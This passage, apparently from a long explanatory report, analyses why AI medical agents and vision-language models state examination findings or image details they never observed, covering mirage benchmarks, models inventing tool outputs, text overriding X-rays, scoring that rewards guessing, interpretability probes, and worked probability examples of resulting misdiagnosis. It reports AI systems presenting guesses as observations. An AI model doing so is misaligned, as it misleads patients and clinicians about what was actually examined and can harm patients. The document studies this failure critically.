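Answering such a prompt with only a number is a less serious fault than writing a paragraph that describes a stroke. The chart test and Phantom-0 therefore measure somewhat different things, and GPT-5's 9% on the first doesn't contradict the high average on the second. The 9% suggests that a model can learn to flag a missing image in one setting without doing so reliably in others.

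Anthropic has tested a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's system card, reports that the model avoided inventing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. The attachments were not necessarily images, so this is only indirect evidence about X-rays.

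The same summary describes a second set of 500 prompts, which asked for actions the model had no tools to carry out, such as running a command or querying a database. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided making something up on 26.0% of these prompts, and Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a made-up command and result. This resembles contextual completion more closely than a mirage does, because the model reports the result of a procedure that never took place.

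Better handling of missing files also doesn't guarantee better handling of missing clinical information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. It lists as a main weakness that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for context when information might be missing.

### When the image is there but the text contradicts it

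In a video consultation, the model nearly always has an image to look at. The more common danger may be that the patient's story suggests one thing and the image shows another. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) created this conflict in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, using 1,000 chest X-rays from American hospital records. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart.

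Eight models were asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. In the ordinary condition, they received the X-ray with its own accompanying text. In the first conflict condition, the researchers kept the X-ray but replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and still scored the answer against the X-ray. In the second, they kept the text but replaced the X-ray, and scored the answer against the original diagnosis. A high score in this second condition means the model followed the text even though the X-ray had changed. The researchers also tested the models with only the text and with only the X-ray.

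| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| X-ray with contradicting text | 18% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| Text with contradicting X-ray (scored against the text) | 82% | 82% | 80% | 78% |

The models scored about as they would have if they had ignored the X-rays whenever they had text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone. If it had still followed the text after the swap, it would have been right 17% of the time, and it was right 18% of the time. Adding the correct X-ray to the correct text gave no measurable benefit. Yet GPT-5 could get some information from an X-ray, since it scored 67% from the X-ray alone and guessing would have scored 50%.

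Restrepo and colleagues also report that 62% of GPT-5's initially correct answers and 66% of Gemini 3 Pro's became wrong, but these figures are too low to match the accuracies. If GPT-5 was right in 83 of 100 cases before the swap and 18 after it, at least 65 of the 83 correct answers (78%) must have become wrong. Perhaps the researchers divided by all the cases instead of the initially correct ones. The accuracies are safer to use.

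It was reasonable for the models to rely on the text. The researchers describe it both as a radiology report and as clinical history, and the text-only scores show that it often gave the answer away. A model that reads X-rays with 67% accuracy would usually do better to rely on a doctor's written account, and nobody had told the models that the text might belong to another patient. The strongest models also did not rely on all text indiscriminately. When the researchers added five distracting older reports, including one of a contradictory chest X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%.

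But the defence is incomplete. The results hardly changed when the researchers tried a prompt that told the models to give the image priority over the report. A doctor given that instruction would at least look harder at the X-ray, and would probably remark that it didn't match the report.

Withholding the text would not be sensible either. Yuan and colleagues point out that radiologists use the reason for a referral and the patient's history to decide which parts of an image deserve attention, and they criticise tests that make models write reports without that information. Context should guide where a model looks, but in the conflict experiment the models seem to have taken their findings from it.

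The experiment covers only chest X-rays and yes-or-no answers. A patient's spoken history is usually weaker evidence than a written report, so a video agent might be less likely to let it override what the video shows. But in a consultation the agent hears the history first and at length, while the visual sign may last a second or two.

### From still images to a live patient

The invented woman with a cough never sent the agent a recording of her lungs, so for ordinary auscultation her video call was much like a Phantom-0 question. The agent lacked the kind of input its statement required. The mirage experiments are most relevant to findings of this kind, which Shah and colleagues also use as their example. The experiments show that models from three companies, including the one that built the video agent, can produce detailed findings with no input to support them and word them as if they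 had observed them.

Reporting an evoked sign that nobody elicited is different from describing a missing image. An agent that reports a weak arm without having asked for the empty can test does have an image of the right patient, and perhaps of the right arm, but the image doesn't show the manoeuvre. In the closest experiment, a model receives a real medical image that is the wrong one for the question, which seems to be harder for models than a blank image. After the corrective training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, mirages on blank images disappeared, and overall mirage rates on invalid inputs fell to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages were on wrong images from the same medical domain as the right one.

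When a model is given an image, it is harder to tell where its description came from, because a plausible one could come from the picture, the text or both. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses this by comparing a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, then looking for signs of the difference in the model's internal activity.

Live video adds the problem of change over time, since a patient's arm may be steady at first and drift after 20 seconds. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested whether models notice when an image is replaced partway through their reasoning. It used 800 pairs of charts, mathematical diagrams and other visual puzzles, with each pair differing just enough to change the correct answer. The models almost always missed the swap, even just after writing that they would check the image again, so such a statement is not evidence that a model has looked.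 Accuracy fell by as much as 60%, and models that reason at length did nearly three times worse than simpler ones. These were not medical images, and a video agent may do better because it receives new frames at every turn.

Other features of the experiments make them a poor guide to a consultation. A Phantom-0 question refers to "this chest X-ray", so the user supplies a false premise and the model accepts it. In the video study, no patient is reported to have claimed that the agent could hear their lungs. The agent brought up the findings itself. That could make the error rarer, since nobody is asking for a description, or harder to prevent, since there is no faulty request to detect. An agent in conversation can also ask the patient to move closer or repeat a movement, while most of these tests allowed only one reply.

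None of the experiments tested sound. Asadi and colleagues included two video benchmarks, but these paired a written question with up to 50 stored frames, and there was no patient to respond. The models they tested were from 2025, and the makers have since released newer ones. No one has published an equivalent of Phantom-0 for breath sounds, or tests that cut off a video agent's camera or microphone during a consultation.

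The 60% rate is the share of direct questions about absent pictures that models answered as if the pictures were there. It can't be used to estimate how often a video agent invents findings, because a consultation may contain dozens of statements, most of them about what the patient has just said and only a few that depend on an examination.

Software can also catch a missing image more easily than a physical exam that was never done. A program can check whether a file has arrived before it passes a question to the model. In a video call, the camera and microphone are running throughout, so the same check would always pass, even when the agent reports rebound tenderness in a belly that nobody has pressed.

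## Why would a model state a finding it has not observed?

Nobody has tested what causes contextual completion. Shah and colleagues attribute it to "underlying next-token prediction objectives", meaning that developers first train these models to predict the next small piece of text, or token. They report no experiment to support this explanation. For example, they did not check whether the agent invented more findings in cases with a more predictable course. Research on why models guess in general suggests further causes, several of which could operate at once.

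### What usually comes next in a written case

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in a huge collection of text. In written medical cases, examination findings normally follow the history. For example, the case that Shah and colleagues wrote for the construction worker begins with the history of his pain, lists the symptoms he denies, and then gives his examination findings, including weakness on the empty can test.

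A doctor who writes "crackles at the left base" has usually listened to the patient's chest with a stethoscope. A model trained on the case report never receives the sound, so it can predict the finding only from the history that comes before it. Pretraining on case reports therefore directly rewards a model for inferring examination results from histories, which is the first half of contextual completion.

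Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 published cases begin like the story of the woman with the cough. Of these, 55 go on to report crackles, 43 report some other lung finding, and 2 mention that nobody listened to the lungs. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would continue her story with a lung finding 98% of the time. It would report crackles 55% of the time, even though we assumed earlier that only 40% of such patients have them. The rate is higher because people tend to write up cases in which there was something to find.

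Dialogue can teach the same pattern. In a sample script for the construction worker, the doctor asks him to lift a water bottle, a stage direction describes him struggling and grimacing, and the doctor announces a positive test. On a live call, the camera has to supply what the stage direction supplied. If it doesn't, the announcement is still a likely next line. (The script was for the actors, and there is no sign that Google trained the agent on it.)

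The best circumstantial evidence for this explanation is the agent's instruction to the myasthenia patient to "follow my finger". Kim and colleagues reproduce another example, from a model's summary of a hospital note. The note recorded that a patient with chest pain denied edema (swelling caused by trapped fluid), but the model wrote that she denied leg swelling. The note didn't mention legs, but doctors most often look for edema there in a heart patient, so the model seems to have filled in the usual place.

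Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise because training fits a model to the overall distribution of language, whatever the training method. Predicting one token at a time may therefore not be the real problem, and they point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. If written cases do teach contextual completion, another way of learning from the same cases would probably teach it too.

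### A guess worded as an observation

The error has a simple description in terms of probability. Before anyone examines the woman's chest, the best available estimate of whether she has crackles is

P(finding | context),

the probability of the finding given everything else known about her, or the prior. After an examination, the best estimate is P(finding | context, observation), which may be much higher or lower.

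The error is to state the prior as an observation. "I can hear crackles" means both that she has crackles and that the agent has heard them. With a prior of 40%, the first claim has a 40% chance of being true. The second has essentially no chance on an ordinary laptop call, so the whole statement has essentially no chance either, even with a prior of 99%.

Some findings are only partly observed. If the room is dark and the video blurred, the video may only slightly change what the agent expected from the patient's history. An agent that then reports a faint rash has observed something, but most of its confidence comes from the history. To report the rash honestly, it would have to convey how little the video contributed.

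Pretraining targets a different probability from either of these, namely that a *text* with this beginning continues with a report of crackles. *Innovation* (2026) makes a similar point about an influential mathematical framework for hallucination, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A sentence about crackles may be ordinary in medical documents and still be false of this woman.

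### Does the theory make such errors unavoidable?

Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors are unavoidable in a well-calibrated pretrained model, even if its training text contains no mistakes. (A model is calibrated if, roughly, the things it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time.) They compare generating a statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model can do the second task if one treats every statement above a certain probability as valid. They then show that

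error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of generated statements that are wrong. The misclassification rate is measured on a test of half valid statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. When plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small, so the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

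Birthdays are the standard example because no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns that recur often in the training text.

Like a birthday, the state of one woman's lungs can't be learned from any amount of medical text. But two women could give the same history word for word when only one has crackles. The theory can't represent this difference because it treats each answer to a given prompt as either always valid or always erroneous. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation under the heading "latent context", meaning facts outside the prompt that determine whether an answer is right.

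Whether the agent *heard* the crackles is much easier to determine. On a call without a digital stethoscope, any claim to have heard them is unsupported, whoever the patient is. This is a general rule, like a rule of spelling, rather than an arbitrary fact like a birthday, so a model could learn it from enough examples. But such examples may be scarce, because most medical text comes from clinics where somebody had a stethoscope. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training and use, called distribution shift, as another source of error.

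The theory doesn't show that contextual completion is inevitable. According to the theory, hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining, and a system could avoid them by answering what it can and otherwise saying "I don't know". Developers do train models further, partly to encourage them to say "I don't know" when they can't answer. Why that training hasn't solved the problem needs a separate explanation.

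### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of scoring models make guessing the best strategy. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

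*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) follows this up with results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the model that guessed.

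The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so the safeguard would make the models look worse under ordinary scoring.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. The table applies their scoring to a model that must say whether a patient it has not examined has a finding. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I can't examine that" earns 0. The other entries are expected scores.

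| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess with a 60% chance of being right | Guess with a 95% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 points | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 points | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, both guesses score higher on average than the honest answer. If 40% of patients like the woman have crackles, the best guess is that she has none, so this scoring would encourage false reassurance as well as invented abnormalities. With a penalty of 3 points, the 60% guess scores lower on average than the honest answer. But the 95% guess still scores higher even with a penalty of 9, although the model has no more examination evidence for it than for the 60% guess.

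The incentive account fits contextual completion least well here, because it concerns answers that are likely to be wrong, whereas a completed finding may well be right. Penalties for wrong answers teach a model to guess only when the guess is likely to be right. To discourage likely but unsupported findings, a scorer would have to penalise any finding stated without an observation, even a correct one.

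Training can also reward confidence in less obvious ways. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and suggests that they can score confident, fluent-sounding answers above accurate ones. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys a model's calibration. One would expect such training to produce a doctor's voice that never hesitates, like the one reviewers noticed in AI co-clinician, though that voice could have other causes.

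The arithmetic behind the incentive account is sound, but it is unknown whether these incentives produced the behaviour of Google's agent, because Shah and colleagues don't describe the rewards used to train it. Their checklists gave no points for an examination the agent couldn't perform, but the residents applied them to a finished system, so those scores can't have caused the error. The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's work on missing images. GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that inputs were missing, answered questions about absent charts much less often than its predecessor. Rewards can evidently change this kind of behaviour, although the two models also differed in other ways.

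### Signals that come too late

A model might give an unsupported answer even when its internal activity contains information that it should not answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such information in ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable text-only questions. Some questions were unanswerable because the researchers had removed one of the several documents needed to answer them. These are perhaps the closest match to a consultation with no examination.

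Just before producing its first token, a model scores every token it could choose. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin something like "I don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

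The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models' internal activity distinguished the two to some extent. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages for individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promote abstaining tended to act in later layers than those that promote answering, and were often too weak to reverse the result.

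Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge, which is probably right for some of the questions. When they trained a small classifier on the activity of these components, it judged answerability correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the models' own margin. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers didn't reflect. But the classifier was wrong on nearly one question in five, and the models may have lacked the information for those questions.

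The models in the study also wrongly declined to answer 32% of the answerable questions, which complicates the idea that training simply turns models into guessers. When the researchers increased the strength of the components that favour abstaining by up to three times, unsupported answers fell by about a third, but refusals to answer answerable questions rose by almost as much. A medical agent adjusted this way might invent fewer findings but also stop reporting some that it had observed.

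None of the questions concerned physical examinations, and the method captures only the choice at the start of a reply. An agent may begin with a well-supported remark about the patient's cough and end the same sentence by reporting crackles it never observed.

### Answering from text or from a false picture

*Mirage Probes* looks for the causes of mirages inside vision-language models. Its central question is whether a model's internal activity can reveal if its answer depended on the image it was given. A video call raises a similar question.

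The researchers started with questions from benchmarks that each come with an image. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every question four times without changing its meaning. The model under study then answered all five versions, once with the image and once without. The researchers labelled the answer given *with* the image as follows:

- It was "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer without the image and the two responses used similar words (a similarity above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions).
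- It was "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said that it was uncertain or couldn't answer.
- It was "ambiguous" if the model answered without the image but gave a different answer or a differently worded one. The researchers left these out of the main experiments.

When one wording of a question produced a mirage-like answer and another wording produced a non-mirage-like one, the researchers paired the two answers. Both answers concerned the same image and nearly the same question, so a difference in topic couldn't explain the difference in label.

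They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal activity. One kind used only the activity recorded with the image present, and another used the difference between the activity with and without the image. For comparison, a text baseline was trained to predict the label from the words of the response alone. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the paired answers, using the running internal state that each layer passes to the next. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

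| Model and method | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (many subjects) | MedXpertQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, image present | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, difference | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words alone | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, image present | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, difference | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, words alone | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

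The probes that used only activity with the image present did better than chance, and more complex probes added little. This suggests that the models' internal activity contains some information about the behaviour, in a fairly simple form. But the advantage over a baseline that uses only the text is sometimes tiny. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, it is 68.0% against 66.7%, with only 18 paired examples to train on. The researchers say that their probes beat this baseline for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but in their appendix, a probe of another part of Ovis scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, which is below the baseline.

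The very high accuracies of the difference probes call for more caution. The label depends on whether the model, when answering without the image, admitted that it couldn't see one, and the difference includes internal activity from that same answer. The probe may therefore be detecting the admission, in which case its accuracy would be weak evidence of how the model used the image when it had one. The text baseline can't rule this out, because the researchers trained it on the words of the answers given with the image.

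The labels are proxies, as the researchers acknowledge. If a patient's history points to pneumonia and the X-ray shows it, a model could use the X-ray properly and still give the same answer, in much the same words, as it would without one. The method would label that answer mirage-like. The label therefore means only that the image made no visible difference to the answer, and the model may still have used it.

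The researchers propose two mechanisms for mirages, based on differences between the benchmarks. In *textual bias*, the model works out an answer from the question and general knowledge alone. With a *spurious image*, it forms an internal representation like the one a real picture would produce, then answers from that. For the woman with the cough, the model would go straight from fever and cough to the word "crackles" under textual bias. The equivalent of a spurious image would be internal activity like that caused by a recording of crackles.

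The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text gives little help. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers required the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the text of a question helps a model find the correct answer. Their Prior Harnessing Index is

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

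A positive value means the question's text made the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The researchers reason that since the text of the VQA-RAD questions didn't help, the model must have relied on a false picture instead.

That is an argument by elimination, and other explanations remain. VQA-RAD questions are short and fairly uniform, which might make them easier to classify whatever the mechanism. When the researchers trained probes only on questions that seemed to require the image, or only on those that didn't, accuracy stayed at about 58–61%, though separating the questions should also have helped if mixing two mechanisms had confused the probes. They also found no trace of mirages in the part of the model that first processes the image, so any false picture would have to form later, in the language model.

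The researchers call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing a model's internal activity and seeing how its answers change. The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Removing questions that give away their answers might reduce textual bias, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model from forming false pictures. The researchers tested two open models on still images, so it is unknown whether either mechanism operates in a live agent built on Gemini, or with sound.

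### Frames, speed and records

The engineering of a live system could contribute as well. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them for contextual completion.

A video agent may process only some of the camera's frames. It can miss a wince that falls between two of those frames, or the start of a slow arm drift that began before the oldest frame it still has. Shah and colleagues also mention low light, poor connections and mirrored camera views. Any of these could leave the agent without a clear result after a manoeuvre is completed, at the point where a doctor in a written case would state one.

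Another possible explanation is that the Talker has to respond quickly enough to sustain a natural conversation, which leaves little time to check each statement against the video. However, when Nagda and colleagues later simulated the full system, it took more than 20 seconds per reply, which would have left time for a check if the system had included one.

How a system records findings may matter more. In the myasthenia case, the Planner recorded results during the eye examination, noting at one point that the muscles tired and at another that the double vision got worse. Shah and colleagues don't say whether such entries include the finding's source. If the Planner recorded an inferred finding without its source, the Talker could later repeat it as established fact. The Planner also keeps examination goals open over several turns. This helped when the patient lowered her arms too soon,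 but an unfinished goal might also make the agent more likely to report a result it never obtained.

Faults like these could explain how an observation goes missing, but not why the agent reports a finding instead of saying that it couldn't tell. They also don't explain the one example Shah and colleagues give very well. More frames and slower replies would not have let the agent hear a patient's lungs through an ordinary laptop, though a better record might have kept the agent from telling the patient about the finding.

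## How can a plausible finding lead to a wrong diagnosis?

A plausible finding can lead to a wrong diagnosis when an agent infers it from a suspected disease and then counts it as evidence for that disease. For example, an agent that suspects appendicitis might report a common sign of appendicitis without having observed it, then become more confident in the diagnosis. The agent has learned nothing new about the patient, but its guess now looks as if an examination had confirmed it.

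Shah and colleagues warn that contextual completion could make plausible findings seem more certain than they are, especially when safety depends on subtle findings. They say it could lead to misdiagnosis and to mistakes in tests and treatment, but they don't report whether it changed the diagnosis in any of their acted cases.

### How far a real sign should change a diagnosis

A 24-year-old man video-calls an agent about pain in his lower right belly that began yesterday. Suppose 30% of men with his story have appendicitis; this is the prior. The relevant sign is rebound tenderness, which Google's agent inferred in the pancreatitis case. Suppose 80% of the men with appendicitis have this sign, as do 30% of those whose pain has another cause. The man and all the numbers are made up.

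The sign's *positive likelihood ratio* is 80% ÷ 30%, so men with appendicitis are about 2.67 times as likely to have the sign as the other men. The *negative likelihood ratio* compares how often the sign is absent in the two groups, and is 20% ÷ 70%, or about 0.29. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* explains that a ratio above 1 makes a disease more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and the effect grows with distance from 1.

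*Likelihood ratios*, an article that takes its examples from glaucoma, describes how to apply these numbers to a patient. The doctor converts the prior into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. If a doctor examines the man and finds rebound tenderness, the calculation is

odds before = 30/70 = 3/7

odds after = 3/7 × 80/30 = 8/7

probability after = 8/(8 + 7) = 53%.

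If the doctor finds no rebound tenderness, the odds are 3/7 × 20/70 = 6/49, and the probability falls to 6/55, or 11%.

These are ordinary changes for a useful sign. The worked example in *Clinical classification in low back pain* also starts from a probability of 30%, and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2.0, the minimum the review considered helpful for establishing a disorder, raises it to 46%. Doctors seldom do this calculation at the bedside, and nobody has shown that AI agents do it at all, but it gives a standard for how much a finding should change anyone's estimate.

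The same result is easier to see by counting 100 men.

| | Appendicitis | Another cause | All | Chance of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 24 | 21 | 45 | 53% |
| Sign absent | 6 | 49 | 55 | 11% |
| Everyone | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |

Before the examination, there is a 45% chance that the man's probability of appendicitis will rise to 53% and a 55% chance that it will fall to 11%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 24% + 6% = 30%, which is where he started. This is true of any real examination if the doctor's probabilities are right. A doctor can't expect the result to raise the probability on average, because any good reason to expect that should already have raised the estimate.

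### How far an invented sign should change it

An invented sign should not change the diagnosis. Suppose the agent reports rebound tenderness in all 100 men, although nobody has pressed on their bellies. The report is equally common in men with and without appendicitis, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The sign's ratio of 2.67 applies only if someone has checked for it. The man's chance of appendicitis is still 30%, but an agent that treats its own report as an observation will raise its estimate to 53%.

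Inventing results in realistic proportions wouldn't help. If the agent reported the sign in 45 of the men, chosen at random, and no sign in the other 55, its estimates would average 30%, as they do after a real examination. But about 30% of the men in each group would have appendicitis, so the agent's estimates would be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

The error grows when an agent invents several signs that fit together. Suppose it also reports guarding, in which the belly muscles tighten when touched, and pain when someone taps on the belly. If each has the same likelihood ratio as rebound tenderness and the agent treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 2.67 three times. The probability rises from 30% to 53%, then 75%, then 89%.

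That would be too high even if a doctor had found all three signs. Inflammation of the lining of the belly can cause all of them, so a patient with one is more likely to have the others, whatever caused the inflammation. *Honey authenticity*, an article about forensic evidence in food testing, says that one may multiply likelihood ratios only if the findings are independent. When two findings are strongly correlated, it suggests cautiously counting only one of them, which would put the man at 53%. It also says that inconclusive results, which have ratios of 1, add nothing however many there are. Three invented signs should therefore leave the man at 30%.

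An agent can make the opposite mistake by inventing a normal result. If it reports no rebound tenderness and then treats that as a real finding, its probability estimate moves to 11%.

| What the agent reports without an examination | Where the agent ends up | Where it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound tenderness | 53% | 30% |
| Rebound tenderness, guarding and pain on tapping | 89% | 30% |
| No rebound tenderness | 11% | 30% |

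The agent's mistake depends on what it expects to find. Only 45 of the 100 men have rebound tenderness, so an agent that always stated the likelier result would report no rebound tenderness in all 100, including the 30 with appendicitis. An agent that had already settled on appendicitis would report the sign, because 80% of people with appendicitis have it.

An agent might also reach its diagnosis from the history alone and invent the exam finding only when it explains the diagnosis. The finding would not affect the diagnosis, but a patient or doctor given the explanation could still mistake the history and the finding for two separate pieces of evidence, even though the agent derived the finding from the history.

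Some invented findings might contain a little real information. If the man winced as he sat down, the agent may have been more inclined to report a tender belly. But the actual evidence is the wince, which could suggest appendicitis much less strongly than rebound tenderness would. If the agent reported the wince instead, a doctor could decide how much weight to give it.

### Why accuracy scores can miss the error

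Tests of medical AI usually check whether the diagnosis was right, so an agent that reports findings it never observed can still do well. In a hypothetical test, 100 patients all describe classic symptoms of appendicitis. Ninety have appendicitis with rebound tenderness, and the other ten have a different condition without it. An agent that examines nobody and always reports rebound tenderness and appendicitis will score 90% on both findings and diagnosis.

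A doctor who examined everyone could score 100% on this test, since the sign separates the two groups perfectly. The agent scores 90%, but it is wrong about all ten atypical patients. These are the patients for whom the examination mattered, because nothing else distinguished them from the rest. If the test had included only typical patients, the agent would also have scored 100%.

Early disease could produce the same problem, since a patient may not yet have the signs a textbook describes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their cases did not cover the real variation in severity or the differences between early and late disease. In a test without that variation, an agent has few chances to be wrong by assuming textbook signs.

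Their results also show how a general score can hide specific faults. AI co-clinician scored 81.67% for choosing a sensible management plan, and the physicians scored 90.00%. The gap was more than twice as wide on the checklists of treatment steps for each case, at 69.17% against 88.33%. In a case of depression, for example, the agent did not properly screen for self-harm. The agent's faults were mostly omissions rather than invented findings, but a general impression of competence could hide an invented finding in the same way.

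Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can diagnose a case correctly and still get its facts wrong. They gave five language models 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and seven annotators with medical training marked the hallucinations in the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had no hallucinations when suggesting a diagnosis, but had rates of 0.25–0.5% when putting events in order or interpreting laboratory results. GPT-4o's rates were much higher, at 22.0% for diagnosis, 24.6% for the order of events and 18.7% for laboratory results.

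In one error the annotators caught, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's findings in the emergency department. This is a false examination finding, though the model was summarising a written case and had no patient to examine. The study is only a rough guide to the size of the problem because the models are old and the annotators often disagreed about how serious an error was. Their average agreement was 0.347 on a scale from 0 to 1.

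### When a guess is useful

A good guess about an examination is valuable, particularly when no doctor is available to do one, and the agent can offer the guess without claiming an observation. It could tell the man that he has about a 45% chance of rebound tenderness. This can't lead anyone to double count, because the 45% is calculated from the 30% prior and the frequency of the sign.

The guess would help the agent decide what to do next. Rebound tenderness is worth checking for in this man because the result is uncertain and either answer would change the probability of appendicitis considerably. The agent could say so and send him to someone who can press on his belly.

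Pretending to have examined the patient might also improve the diagnosis itself, which would make the objection harder to answer. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 scored higher on questions with missing images when nobody told it to guess. Perhaps a model would likewise use its knowledge better if it proceeded as though it had examined the patient.

The result may not carry over, because people write benchmark questions around an image, and the wording can hint at what the image shows. A patient describing a stomach ache does not know what an examination would find. Even if pretending did help, the agent could imagine the examination while working out its answer and still tell the patient that nobody had done one. Better accuracy would be a reason to let the agent speculate privately, but a claim to have observed a finding would still be false.

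### How the error could harm a patient

Whether a wrong probability harms the man depends on how people act on it. Suppose a clinic tells patients with less than a 15% chance of appendicitis to wait at home, sends those between 15% and 80% for an examination and a scan, and refers those above 80% directly for surgery. (This is simplified, since a surgeon would normally examine the man before operating.) At his true probability of 30%, the man should have the examination and scan.

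If the agent invents a normal result, the patient stays at home. The clinic expects 11 of every 100 men it sends home on this basis to have appendicitis, but 30 do. Their illness may get worse while they wait, and the reassurance may make them slower to seek help.

If the agent invents three abnormal signs, the man goes to the surgeon. The clinic expects that 11 of every 100 men it refers will turn out not to have appendicitis, but the real number is 70. Some of those 70 may have an operation they don't need, and some may have a different illness, such as a kidney stone, that nobody looks for because the diagnosis seems settled.

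Mistakes by human doctors show that such errors are realistic. For *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015) collected 208 accounts of errors resulting from a poor or missing examination. According to Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam*, nobody had done the relevant examination in 63% of the cases. In another 14%, the doctor found the right sign but misinterpreted it. The consequences included a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76% of cases and an incorrect diagnosis in 27%. Verghese and colleagues also list unnecessary exposure to radiation and to the contrast dye used in some scans.

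These percentages describe the accounts and don't measure how often poor examinations cause harm. Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam* explains that researchers asked 5,000 physicians in a survey for first-hand stories of such errors. Doctors probably remembered the dramatic ones. None of the accounts involved an AI agent, but the most common cause, an examination that nobody did, is also part of contextual completion.

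*Importance Of Thorough Physical Examination* (Asif, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient whom doctors first diagnosed with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that usually gets better. The patient had actually had several strokes caused by a heart infection, and an incorrect examination had led to the misdiagnosis. One common way to tell the two conditions apart is to ask the patient to raise both eyebrows, since Bell's palsy usually weakens the forehead and a stroke often spares it. A video agent could easily ask for this. If it instead assumed that a stroke patient had Bell's palsy and reported a weak forehead without asking, it could miss the normal forehead movement that should have warned it about the stroke.

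### Why a false finding can outlast the consultation

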